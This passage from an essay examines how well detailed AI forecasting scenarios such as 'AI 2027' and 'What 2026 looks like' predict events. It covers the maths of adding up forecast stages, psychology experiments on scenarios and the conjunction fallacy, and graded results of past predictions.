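The most likely story can also be very untypical. Lifland gave Filan the example of something extraordinary that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will always leave it out, which Lifland called "a bit degenerate". Over five years, the story with no such events has a 16% chance of being right, while any particular story with a single event in a named month has only about 0.5%. The uneventful story is therefore the most likely one, even though there is an 84% chance that at least one such event happens.

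The most likely scenario changes if the writer describes the future in less detail, because "at least one extraordinary event by 2030" is much more likely than "none". Lifland said the *AI 2027* team never worked out exactly what it was trying to maximise. They aimed for the most likely version of the most important developments, filled in details they knew were improbable, and tried to keep the story from being too normal. He later thought they probably should have included more extraordinary events, though critics could then have called each one far-fetched.

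### Adding up the stages

If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include one. Picking the most likely waiting time leads to the opposite error. It puts the first event in the first month, because the event can come later only if it hasn't already happened, but the median wait is 23 months.

AI scenarios usually have several waits in a row, such as the time until AI does all coding, then until it does all AI research, then until superintelligence. Each stage can take far longer than expected but can't take less than no time. A common way to describe such a duration is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a normal bell curve. If the median is *m* and the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, then

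mode = *m* × e^(−σ²)  and  mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2)

A stage with a median length of one year and σ = 1 has a 68% chance of lasting between 0.37 and 2.7 years. The table shows the results for three such stages in a row, with independent lengths.

| | One stage | Three times the figure for one stage | True figure for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.37 years | 1.1 years | about 2.5 years |
| Median | 1 year | 3 years | about 4 years |
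| Mean | 1.65 years | 4.9 years | 4.9 years |

A scenario that gives each of the three stages its most likely duration ends after 1.1 years, but the chance of finishing that soon is only about 2%. Using each stage's median duration gives a total of three years, which is also too short, since the chance of finishing by then is about one in three. The total is short only if every stage is fairly short, so one long delay is enough to make it long. Each stage has a 24% chance of taking more than two years, but the chance that at least one of them does is 57%.

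The size of the error depends on how uncertain the stages are. At σ = 0.5, the modes add up to 2.3 years and the medians to 3, while the true median total is about 3.2. The error also depends on whether the stages are independent. If a chip shortage slowed all three equally, a long first stage would mean long second and third stages, and the median total would be exactly 3 years. Real stages are probably somewhere in between, because they share some causes of delay but each also has its own. Even if all three moved together, the most likely total at σ = 1 would be 1.1 years, far below the median.

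### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* team took its date from Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI when the work began, not from adding up modes. Two months before publication, his median moved to 2028, so 2027 was still his most likely year but no longer his median. Lifland told Filan that basically everyone on the team considered 2027 at or near the most likely year.

The three-stage example shows that a forecaster can hold both views without contradiction. The total in that example has a mode of about 2.5 years and a median of about 4, a gap of about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's gap at publication was about a year. Lifland's median was 2031, so his gap was about four years, which requires a longer tail of late dates.

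One reader thought it slightly disingenuous to use the most likely year (the mode) instead of the median. A member of the team replied that the mode was fine if it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers were open about using it. By that rule, a 2.5-year story would be acceptable in the three-stage example, because the chance of things going that fast or faster is about one in four, but the 1.1-year story would not. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes 2027 as having become "more of an illustrative early scenario" by the time the team wrote it. That seems a fair reading of the dates, though many readers took the title as the team's central forecast.

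Kokotajlo's year-by-year method in *What 2026 looks like* may have produced a better example of a story whose outcome comes earlier than its author's median forecast. The method led to an AI takeover in 2027, while his median at the time was about 2029. Adding up the likely length of each stage would be expected to produce such a gap, but this is a single case, and the two dates may not refer to the same milestone.

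Comparing an old likeliest year with a new median can also make a change of mind look larger than it was. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had made this comparison. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 (taken as the middle of that year) to December 2030, but counting from the old likeliest year of 2027 makes the delay look like three to four years. Lifland's median had moved by about three and a half years, to January 2035. Both shifts came from new evidence and changes to the team's models, not from skewed distributions. The project also warned that setting every input of a model to its median can give a very different date from the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs, as in the difference between three and four years in the table.

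By November 2026 the gap had largely closed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Their forecast again matched the year in the scenario's title, but it relied on evidence that didn't exist when they wrote the scenario.

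### How detail might help

Detail can improve accuracy only if writing the whole scenario changes the writer's estimates of its parts or helps people correct those estimates later.

Writing a story can improve the first forecast by exposing missing steps. Kokotajlo told Collier that when people try to write out a future they expect, they sometimes find plot holes they can't fix. The *AI 2027* team tried for some time to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving AI safety within a few months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. This made them less hopeful about such an outcome, though other writers might have found a way.

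Forgetting a stage that has to happen before the next one can begin also biases a forecast, always making the predicted date too early. Forecasters sometimes allow for such stages without knowing what they are. In an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead added a minimum of six months to a quarter of his simulated takeoffs for this reason. Lifland had already forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, later than the *AI 2027* model's December 2028, because the model might contain unknown mistakes. A general allowance like this is crude, but a writer who identifies the missing stage can estimate its length.

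Kokotajlo also described the reverse case, in which someone dismisses a possibility, writes it out, and finds that every step makes sense. The conjunction rule is a reason for caution here. If the forecaster had ignored a path with a 1% chance, discovering it should raise the outcome's probability by at most one percentage point. A larger change is justified only if the story removes an objection that also applied to many other paths.

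Writing a story can also raise questions that nobody had asked. While writing about 2026, Kokotajlo reached a point where hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots, and began to wonder what the chatbots would say about their own feelings and place in the world. He told Collier that he thought of the question only because he was writing the scenario. Adding such a question broadens the first forecast, but it makes the existing figures more accurate only if the answer affects them, as it might if public sympathy for chatbots led to laws that slowed AI companies.

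Detail also makes writers consider linked variables together. Suppose a forecaster gives AI revenue a 50% chance of passing $1 trillion by some date, and AI computing power a 50% chance of growing tenfold by then. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. But revenue pays for chips, and if computing power has a 90% chance of growing tenfold when revenue passes $1 trillion, the chance of both is 45%. Accounting for the link improves the estimate that both will happen, but leaves each 50% figure unchanged. The individual figures improve when one variable is much better known than the other. For example, power stations already under construction limit how much computing a company can run in two years, and so limit its revenue.

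A writer can still miss these links when writing a story. *What 2026 looks like* describes in detail what AI companions could do, including playing video games with their users, but not what they would cost. Kokotajlo later realised that processing the video would be very expensive and bring in little extra money, and told Collier that he should have done more rough calculations about the business side.

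The remaining argument for detail is that it exposes errors sooner, which helps with later revisions. Someone who predicts only that superintelligence will arrive in 2032 can learn little from what happens in 2027. Writers who give figures for every year can check the first ones almost immediately and adjust the later dates to the observed pace. The AI Futures Project cites this as a benefit of the concrete predictions in *AI 2027*. Other people can also find errors before the dates arrive. The project offered at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

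Averaging more figures gives a better estimate of the overall pace of progress because some of their errors cancel out. If a single figure is typically off by 30%, the average of nine figures with unrelated errors will typically be off by 10%. But errors in a scenario are rarely unrelated, since one wrong assumption can affect many figures. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will still typically be off by about 22%.

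A list of dated point forecasts would allow the same checks, but a story also describes how the early figures lead to the later events, so readers know which early misses matter. If China buys fewer chips than predicted, for example, a reader of *AI 2027* can see that the race between the US and China should be less close. But early checks test only the early figures. Even if revenue and benchmark scores matched the scenario perfectly through 2026, its account of what happens once AI takes over the research could still be wrong.

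## Experiments on scenarios, decomposition and forecast accuracy

Adding an event to a story cannot make the story more probable. Whether reading or writing a story makes people's forecasts worse is a separate question, which researchers have tested in experiments since about 1980. Most participants read short scenarios that someone else had written. Many experiments measured only participants' confidence, and far fewer checked whether their forecasts were right.

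### A cause makes an outcome seem likelier

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high as the first group's, when it should have been no higher.

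Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The table also includes their second question for the congress, about oil, and one they asked students. The figures are geometric means.

| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (cause: a dramatic price rise) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
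| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (cause: an earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

None of these events happened, so in each case the people who saw the longer description gave less accurate forecasts. The absolute differences were less than one percentage point.

Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was closer to real life than a side-by-side comparison, because an analyst usually considers one critical event and has no reason to compare it with a broader one. Most people read *AI 2027* the same way. They reach an AI takeover at the end of a chain of causes, and nobody asks them beforehand how likely a takeover is by any route.

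People are more likely to overestimate the probability of a combination of events when the events seem linked. When 115 students compared "Mr. F. has had one or more heart attacks" with the same statement plus "and he is over 55 years old", 58% wrongly chose the longer one as more probable. In another group, where the age statement was about an unrelated Mr. G., the error rate fell to 29%. Scenario writers work hard to connect each event to the one before, and this result suggests that the better they do it, the more readers will overestimate the probability of the whole scenario.

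Small changes in wording can prevent many of these errors. In another version, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% wrongly gave the second group a higher figure. The error rate was 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55, 25% when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, and 11% with both changes. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies, and these figures partly support him. Collins recounts the dispute in detail in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. A forecaster could use this method by asking in how many of 100 possible futures both events happen, though possible futures can't be counted the way men in a survey can.

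Tversky and Kahneman chose problems that would produce errors, so their percentages don't show how often forecasters make this mistake in ordinary work. They accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

### Imagining many alternatives

Tversky and Derek Koehler later developed support theory, which holds that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more likely. In one of their studies, students put the chance that a random death in the United States had a natural cause at 58%. Other students' estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The true figure is above 90%, so splitting the category made the total more accurate. But splitting a category raises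 the estimate even when it is already too high.

Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting political experts' forecasts, found a case where imagining scenarios made forecasts worse. He had experts imagine a range of futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had also raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen. Tetlock describes the exercise in his book *Expert Political Judgment*, which the 2006 essay *Mind Wide Open* summarises.

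Rescaling the figures to add up to 100% wouldn't restore the original accuracy. Suppose an expert starts with a 50% chance that Canada stays together and 50% for all other outcomes, and the exercise raises only the second figure, to 108%. After rescaling, the chance that Canada stays together is 50/158, or 32%, which is less accurate than the original 50% because Canada did stay together.

Tetlock's most accurate forecasters were generally "foxes", who draw on many ideas, while "hedgehogs" rely on one big theory. In this exercise, the foxes who specialised in the topic were most prone to the error. Hedgehogs avoided it because they dismissed the unusual possibilities. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found that experts with strong theories were also more likely to reject the idea that historical events had nearly gone another way.

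Thinking about how one might be wrong can still help. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked people to list reasons for and against both possible answers to a question before choosing one. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much better. Listing objections to one answer is quite different from presenting a set of vivid stories, because people can assign some probability to each story.

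These results suggest that readers of a single detailed AI scenario will probably overestimate how likely it is. Readers of a set of contrasting scenarios, such as the UK government's five, may give too much weight to every scenario in the set and too little to futures it leaves out.

### Confidence after reading a scenario

Companies often use several scenarios to discourage overconfidence in any one forecast, but experiments give little evidence that this works. In 1987, Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol asked people to forecast sales from past figures. Some also received optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios. The scenarios made people more confident but no more accurate, according to *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019).

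Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 psychology students read no scenarios, one or two, then forecast a variable such as world population or Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario raised confidence, and two conflicting scenarios didn't lower it compared with one. Nobody can grade all the forecasts until the 2040s, so the study provides evidence only about confidence.

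In an earlier study by Paul Schoemaker, business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after working with scenarios. Schoemaker had no control group and measured something different from Kuhn and Sniezek, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kuhn and Sniezek treated confidence and uncertainty as separate, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty. Someone can therefore give a wider range for GDP in 2035 and also feel surer that the forecast is good.

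In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied transport executives, planners and other experts whose advice would inform real decisions about roads, railways and ports over 30 years. The experts judged each investment before the exercise, after spending a morning on one scenario, and after hearing about all the scenarios. In the study at a US seaport, about 70% of 285 judgements changed between the first and last rounds. Average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814.

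Experts became more favourable to an investment if it looked useful in the scenario they had studied, and less favourable if it didn't. The organisers had assigned the scenarios largely at random, so an expert's advice on a real railway depended partly on which scenario they happened to get. After seeing several scenarios, experts preferred more flexible ways of making the investments, which may be good planning whether or not any of the scenarios comes true. Phadnis and colleagues had no control group either, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice.

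Reading two opposing scenarios can make each one more persuasive. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made more extreme forecasts from a scenario, and were more confident in those forecasts, if they had also seen a scenario pointing the other way. Logically, a forecast of what happens in an AI boom should not depend on whether the forecaster has also read about an AI bust.

### Accuracy with and without scenarios

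Goodwin and colleagues provide the clearest test of accuracy. They showed 68 business students graphs of the past 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets, and asked them to forecast the following week's demand and set a production order. One group saw only the graphs. The others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded either mildly or strongly. The researchers had generated the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the right forecast was always 125.

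| Group | Average error, in units | Expected sales from the group's production orders |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 | – |

The scenarios made the average error about 40% larger, and the orders that followed were worse too. The students who read them seem to have paid attention to the scenario that matched the latest figure and ignored the other. Demand in the final week should have had no effect on the forecast for the next week, but each extra unit raised it by about 1.1 units without scenarios and about 1.5 units with them.

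The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence. Each student estimated the chance that demand would be within 5% of their forecast. The variation implied by these estimates was too small in 402 of 408 cases, with no significant difference between the groups. Even so, the students who had read scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts.

This is good evidence that an irrelevant story can make a forecast worse. It can't show whether a relevant one would help, because demand for the phones was constant and the scenarios contained nothing true about it. For example, one described a dispute with a supplier that could never affect sales. A passage in an AI scenario about how long it takes to build a power station does contain useful information. But people reading about AI may make the same mistake as the students and treat one quarter of rapid progress as confirmation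 of the fastest scenario they know. Sevilla and Edelman raised a similar concern in their podcast.

Scenarios may do less harm when people start from a good statistical forecast. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (Önkal, Sayım and Gönül, 2013), participants received a model's predictions as well as past data. Those who also received scenarios changed the model's predictions less. That would improve accuracy if the model forecast better than the people adjusting its predictions, as the software did in the phone experiment.

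In all these studies, the participants received scenarios instead of writing them. Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019), in *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, came closer to the situation of someone like Dean. In December 2015, they asked 40 Turkish students to imagine that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering and write down what might follow within six months. Turkey made that decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could check what the students had written.

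The students' first scenarios contained 176 forecasts, although nobody had asked for any, and 44% of them came true. Students who made more forecasts were neither more nor less accurate. It is hard to say whether 44% is good, because Wicke and colleagues had no group that made forecasts without a story. Most of the forecasts were vague, such as "more economic regulation in Turkey", and a generous reader could easily have counted most of them as correct.

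The researchers also rated the quality of all 135 student scenarios and gave 98.5% of them the top mark for coherence, meaning that the ideas in a scenario didn't contradict one another. More than half of the forecasts in the first scenarios were still wrong. A story without contradictions seems easy to write, at least when it is only about a page long, so it is weak evidence that the writer can forecast.

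### Breaking a quantity into parts

Decomposition means estimating a quantity from its parts, as Dean did when he multiplied a consumer AI company's users by what each pays. It resembles a scenario because the final figure depends on several smaller judgements, but the forecaster doesn't have to tell a story about how the company gained those users.

Whether decomposition helps depends on how well the forecaster knows the parts. Suppose a forecast multiplies two parts, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, and their errors are unrelated. The errors sometimes cancel, so the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7. With four such parts, it is typically wrong by a factor of 4, so decomposition is worthwhile only if a direct guess would typically be wrong by more than that.

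Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested whether decomposition improves accuracy in the early 1990s, with 280 people who made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. It helped when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse. AI revenue in 2032 looks like a quantity for which decomposition should help, because a direct guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But the participants were estimating existing facts, and some of the parts were fairly well known, whereas nobody knows how many people will pay for AI in 2032 or how much they will pay.

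The errors in the parts may also be related. If Dean is too optimistic about how useful AI will be, he will probably overestimate both the number of users and what they pay, and the two errors will multiply.

### Training forecasters to use scenarios

The best evidence in favour of scenarios comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of more than 500 political and economic events. The researchers assigned some volunteers to a short training course and measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened.

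According to Wicke and colleagues, training in the use of scenarios significantly improved these scores. The course, which took less than an hour in its later form, improved them by 6% to 11% over the four years. Forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points overall, and training and teamwork together reduced this to 1 point.

But this training had little in common with writing *AI 2027*. It taught people to consider several futures, use decision trees, question their assumptions, and look at the best and worst cases. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%, the error that Tetlock's experts made about Canada. Each forecast was a probability for one question, and forecasters didn't have to choose a path and follow it to the end. The results therefore support thinking through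 alternatives while guarding against these two errors. They don't show how much of the gain, if any, came from the scenarios.

The training probably also worked better because many of the tournament's questions resolved within months. Forecasters could revise their probabilities often and soon learned how accurate they had been.

### Correcting probabilities that conflict

Researchers have also tested whether coherence itself improves accuracy. A forecaster would commit the conjunction fallacy by giving AI a 20% chance of automating coding by a certain date but a 30% chance of automating coding and then causing mass unemployment. The nearest coherent pair of figures, measured by squared distance, is 25% for each.

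| What happens | Total squared error, original figures | Total squared error, corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't automate coding | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| It does, without mass unemployment | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| It does, with mass unemployment | 1.130 | 1.125 |

The corrected figures have a lower total error in every case. Mathematicians have proved that when a set of probabilities breaks the rules, moving it to the nearest set that obeys them reduces the total squared error whatever happens. The improvement can be tiny, though, and an individual figure can get worse. For example, if AI doesn't automate coding, the first figure would have been more accurate left at 20%.

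The rule also covers only the smallest possible correction to a set of probabilities, so it does not apply when a scenario writer finds that a growth rate conflicts with an automation figure and changes whichever is easier.

Christopher Karvetski and colleagues used this idea in 2013 to combine forecasts from many people. They asked each person extra, logically related questions, corrected the answers for coherence, and gave more weight to people whose original answers had been more coherent. This reduced error by up to 30% compared with a simple average. The extra questions seem to have helped identify people who knew the subject or had thought about it carefully.

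In 2018 Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested about 50 intelligence analysts on a problem with a known correct answer. Half had learned a standard step-by-step procedure for weighing competing hypotheses, and they were slightly less accurate than the other half. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to be logically consistent and then averaging them across analysts reduced the error by 61%. Part of that gain came from averaging, so a lone scenario writer should expect a smaller gain from making the figures agree.

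Tests on AI forecasters give similar results. Daniel Paleka and colleagues asked language models sets of related questions, such as the chances of each party winning the same election, and measured how much a trader could earn by betting against the contradictions. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores. Coherence is therefore a useful sign of accuracy for AI models as well as people, though a model that gave every event a 50% chance could be coherent on many such questions without providing any information about which events were more likely.

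At least one study has directly tested whether writing stories improves an AI model's forecasts. In 2024 Van Pham and Scott Cunningham asked ChatGPT about events that happened after its training data ended, either by requesting a prediction or by asking for a story set later in which characters looked back on what had happened. With GPT-4, the stories were much more accurate on the main acting awards at the 2022 Oscars. This may have more to do with the model's training than with any benefit from detail, because the developer had trained it to be cautious about direct predictions, and fiction may have got around that. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tried 38 prompts on several models. Most made almost no difference to accuracy. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, and telling a model to use Bayesian reasoning made its forecasts less accurate.

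### From short tasks to a scenario of the 2030s

These experiments apply more to the readers of AI scenarios than to the writers. A reader of *AI 2027* is in much the same position as the analysts in Istanbul or the students in Kuhn and Sniezek's study, with a story that someone else wrote and little time to question it. Such readers will probably become more confident and overrate the path they have read about, as the analysts did despite their expertise.

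The *AI 2027* team spent months on its scenario, while the Turkish students had less than two hours. With more time, writers can look up facts and notice missing steps, which the experiments gave people little chance to do, but they can also grow more attached to a story. None of the studies measured which effect is stronger.

Accuracy also depends on how far ahead experts forecast. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, some of which could not be fully checked until 2022. They chose these subjects because change in them is rare and slow, which gave the experts a reasonable chance of success. Specialists did better than other experts on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster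 with distance in time on the topics where expertise had not helped at short range. This gives some reason to trust scenario writers' longer-range forecasts if they do well on questions about the next year or two. But AI progress is fast and frequent, so the result may not carry over.

Past forecasts can't easily supply the missing evidence. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, and found that many were too vague to grade and that the facts needed to grade others were hard to find.

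A direct test would randomly assign forecasters either to write a year-by-year scenario or to spend the same time on a list of separate forecasts, and then grade both groups on the same questions. If forecasters varied as much as the students in the phone experiment, detecting a 10% difference in average error would require roughly 300 people in each group. Far fewer people than that have published detailed AI scenarios. Researchers could instead run AI models as forecasters thousands of times each, but copies of one model share most of their errors, so 300 copies would be much less informative than 300 people.

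## How the written AI scenarios have matched events

Few people have published detailed AI scenarios, but some are now old enough to grade. The five years Kokotajlo covered in *What 2026 looks like* are almost over. *AI 2027* has reached the end of 2026, the last year its writers thought they could forecast with much confidence. Readers, other forecasters and the writers themselves have graded both scenarios, using methods ranging from an hour of marking by intuition to a spreadsheet of dated figures.

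### Thirty-five predictions from 2021

In 2025, a reader of *What 2026 looks like* went through the chapters for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and listed 35 statements that could reasonably count as predictions. Each scored 2 if clearly right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if clearly wrong.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
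| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The bottom row adds up the yearly counts. The grader's own total row has 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which leaves out two predictions. The grader also gave the average score as 1.43 out of 2, but the average from the yearly counts is 1.34. Either way, a little over half the predictions were right, and accuracy fell over the years.

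The technical predictions generally did better than the ones about society, and Kokotajlo tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do. One of the most impressive technical predictions was that the largest training run up to 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The grader cited as evidence a model that used 3.5 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as much. Another reader pointed out that Grok-2, trained in 2024 with about 3 × 10²⁵, was a much better match, so the grade was fair even though the grader's original evidence was poor.

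The grader spent about an hour on the scores and relied mostly on intuition, with a few quick searches. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Kokotajlo's co-author Lifland, who did not check every item. When the language model o3-mini graded the predictions for 2022 and 2023, its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on the two-point scale, partly because it couldn't search the web. It also found two predictions that the human had missed, so the number of predictions counted depends on the grader too.

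Some statements were vague enough for careful readers to disagree about whether they came true. Kokotajlo predicted that in 2024 the hype about AI would begin to fade and growth in chatbot users would slow. The grader listed this among the predictions that seemed furthest off, while another reader thought it was exactly right.

The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on) and multiplied this by the correctness score. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had averaged 2.50 in an earlier project with the same scoring, but his predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. Multiplying the scores also favours unlikely predictions, since one of difficulty 5 with a 25% chance of coming true earns 2.5 points on average, while a certain one of difficulty 1 earns only 2. It is also hard to judge in 2025 how surprising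 a statement about chatbots would have seemed in 2021. Still, every prediction that was clearly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo's clear errors weren't about things that experts already agreed on.

### Right about agents, wrong about how they arrived

Kokotajlo reviewed the scenario in his 2026 interview with Collier and said he had got the order of the main technical steps right, from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write "notes to self" before answering (now called reasoning models), and then to agents that can use a computer. He said he had also got the years roughly right, partly through luck. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and thought the real number was already in the billions. He cited this and his forecast that AI would add nothing to GDP growth by 2026 as signs that he had, if anything,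 slightly underestimated AI's spread.

But his explanation for the agents was wrong. He had expected companies to combine language models with the game-playing AI of the 2010s and train them on games such as Diplomacy. Companies instead trained them on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. His prediction that capable agents would arrive in 2025 would therefore get full credit for the outcome but none for the reason. A wrong reason matters more in a scenario than in a point forecast, because each step of a scenario is supposed to follow from the one before.

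He was also wrong about chip factories. In the scenario, the chip shortage eases in 2024 because the industry has had time to build many new factories. The 2025 grader found seven that had opened since 2022. Only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced chips. Collier noted that the shortage had worsened, especially for high-bandwidth memory.

The largest error was about propaganda. Kokotajlo had expected a vast increase in AI persuasion and censorship, with liberals and conservatives using entirely separate online services by 2026. He told Collier that he had basically missed on this, but that the effect of propaganda might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or might be negligible. Only the platforms and the people running the bots would have the data, so outsiders can check his prediction about separate services but not the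 one about persuasion.

### How to calculate a pace multiplier

Marking a prediction right or wrong throws away information when an event happens, but late. For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project therefore calculates a pace multiplier. For a milestone with a date, the simplest version is

pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it really took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The leading company in the scenario is worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at about one third of the scenario's pace.

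The project's own score for valuation was 44%. A grader can also fix the date and compare the actual rise in value with the predicted rise, but the two methods agree only if the real and predicted paths have the same shape. Company valuations are especially hard to grade because they stay flat for months and then jump when investors agree on a new price.

Expressing a delay as a pace can make it look much more serious. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that events had reached the scenario's August 2025 by the end of September, and described progress as only about a month behind. But events had taken five months to cover the scenario's first four, a pace of 0.8. If that pace continued, the developments that the scenario puts in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 26 months and arrive in June 2027, five months late.

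### The first year of *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It concluded that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. Individual results varied widely.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | about 0.2 |
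| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | above 1 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
| 80% time horizon | – | – | 0.66 or 1.04 |
| Speed-up of AI research due to AI | – | – | 0.17 |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real faults in software. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out. It was forecast to rise by 13 points but rose by 2.5, and dividing the actual rise by the forecast rise gives the figure of about 0.2. Even at the end of 2025, the best score was only 81%. The time horizon has two figures because actual progress was compared with both the incorrectly drawn curve that the team published and the model behind the forecast.

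The revenue prediction was the clearest success. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion the year before. A forecast of sharply slower growth after 2024 would have been much too low.

The research speed-up had the worst score, and a critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that it was also the most important item, because the whole scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% was misleading. After publication, they had decided that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought, so the starting point was wrong as well as the later figures.

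An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a scenario has AI research going 1.2 times as fast as normal at the start of the year and 1.5 times as fast at the end. The forecasters later decide that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.25. Measured from the old starting point, the speed-up has grown by 0.05 instead of the predicted 0.30, which is 17% of the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected one, it has grown by 0.20, which is 67%. The first percentage measures how far events are behind the scenario, and the second measures how quickly AI's contribution is growing. Both are useful, but only the second should affect how fast a forecaster expects the speed-up to grow.

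Nobody knows the true speed-up very precisely either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, cite a METR study of software developers that found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, and a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4x. METR thought its result was too low, because people who find AI useful were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff, on the other hand, may overestimate how much their company's product helps them.

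### Where the 65% comes from

The overall figure depends on how the grader averages the results. The AI Futures Project grouped its 15 predictions into categories, such as compute and revenue, and averaged the categories to get between 58% and 66%. Averaging the predictions directly gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged a pace of 1, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 for the overall figure to be 75%. The project preferred the lower figure because its main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of compute, not how much compute there will be. That reason is sensible, and the choice did not flatter the team. But another grader could just as easily have used the same spreadsheet to report that progress was at 84% of the speed *AI 2027* predicted.

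Even the compute figures involve some guesswork, because companies no longer publish them. The project's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, which would mean that the largest training run had stopped growing. But the project couldn't rule out a bigger one.

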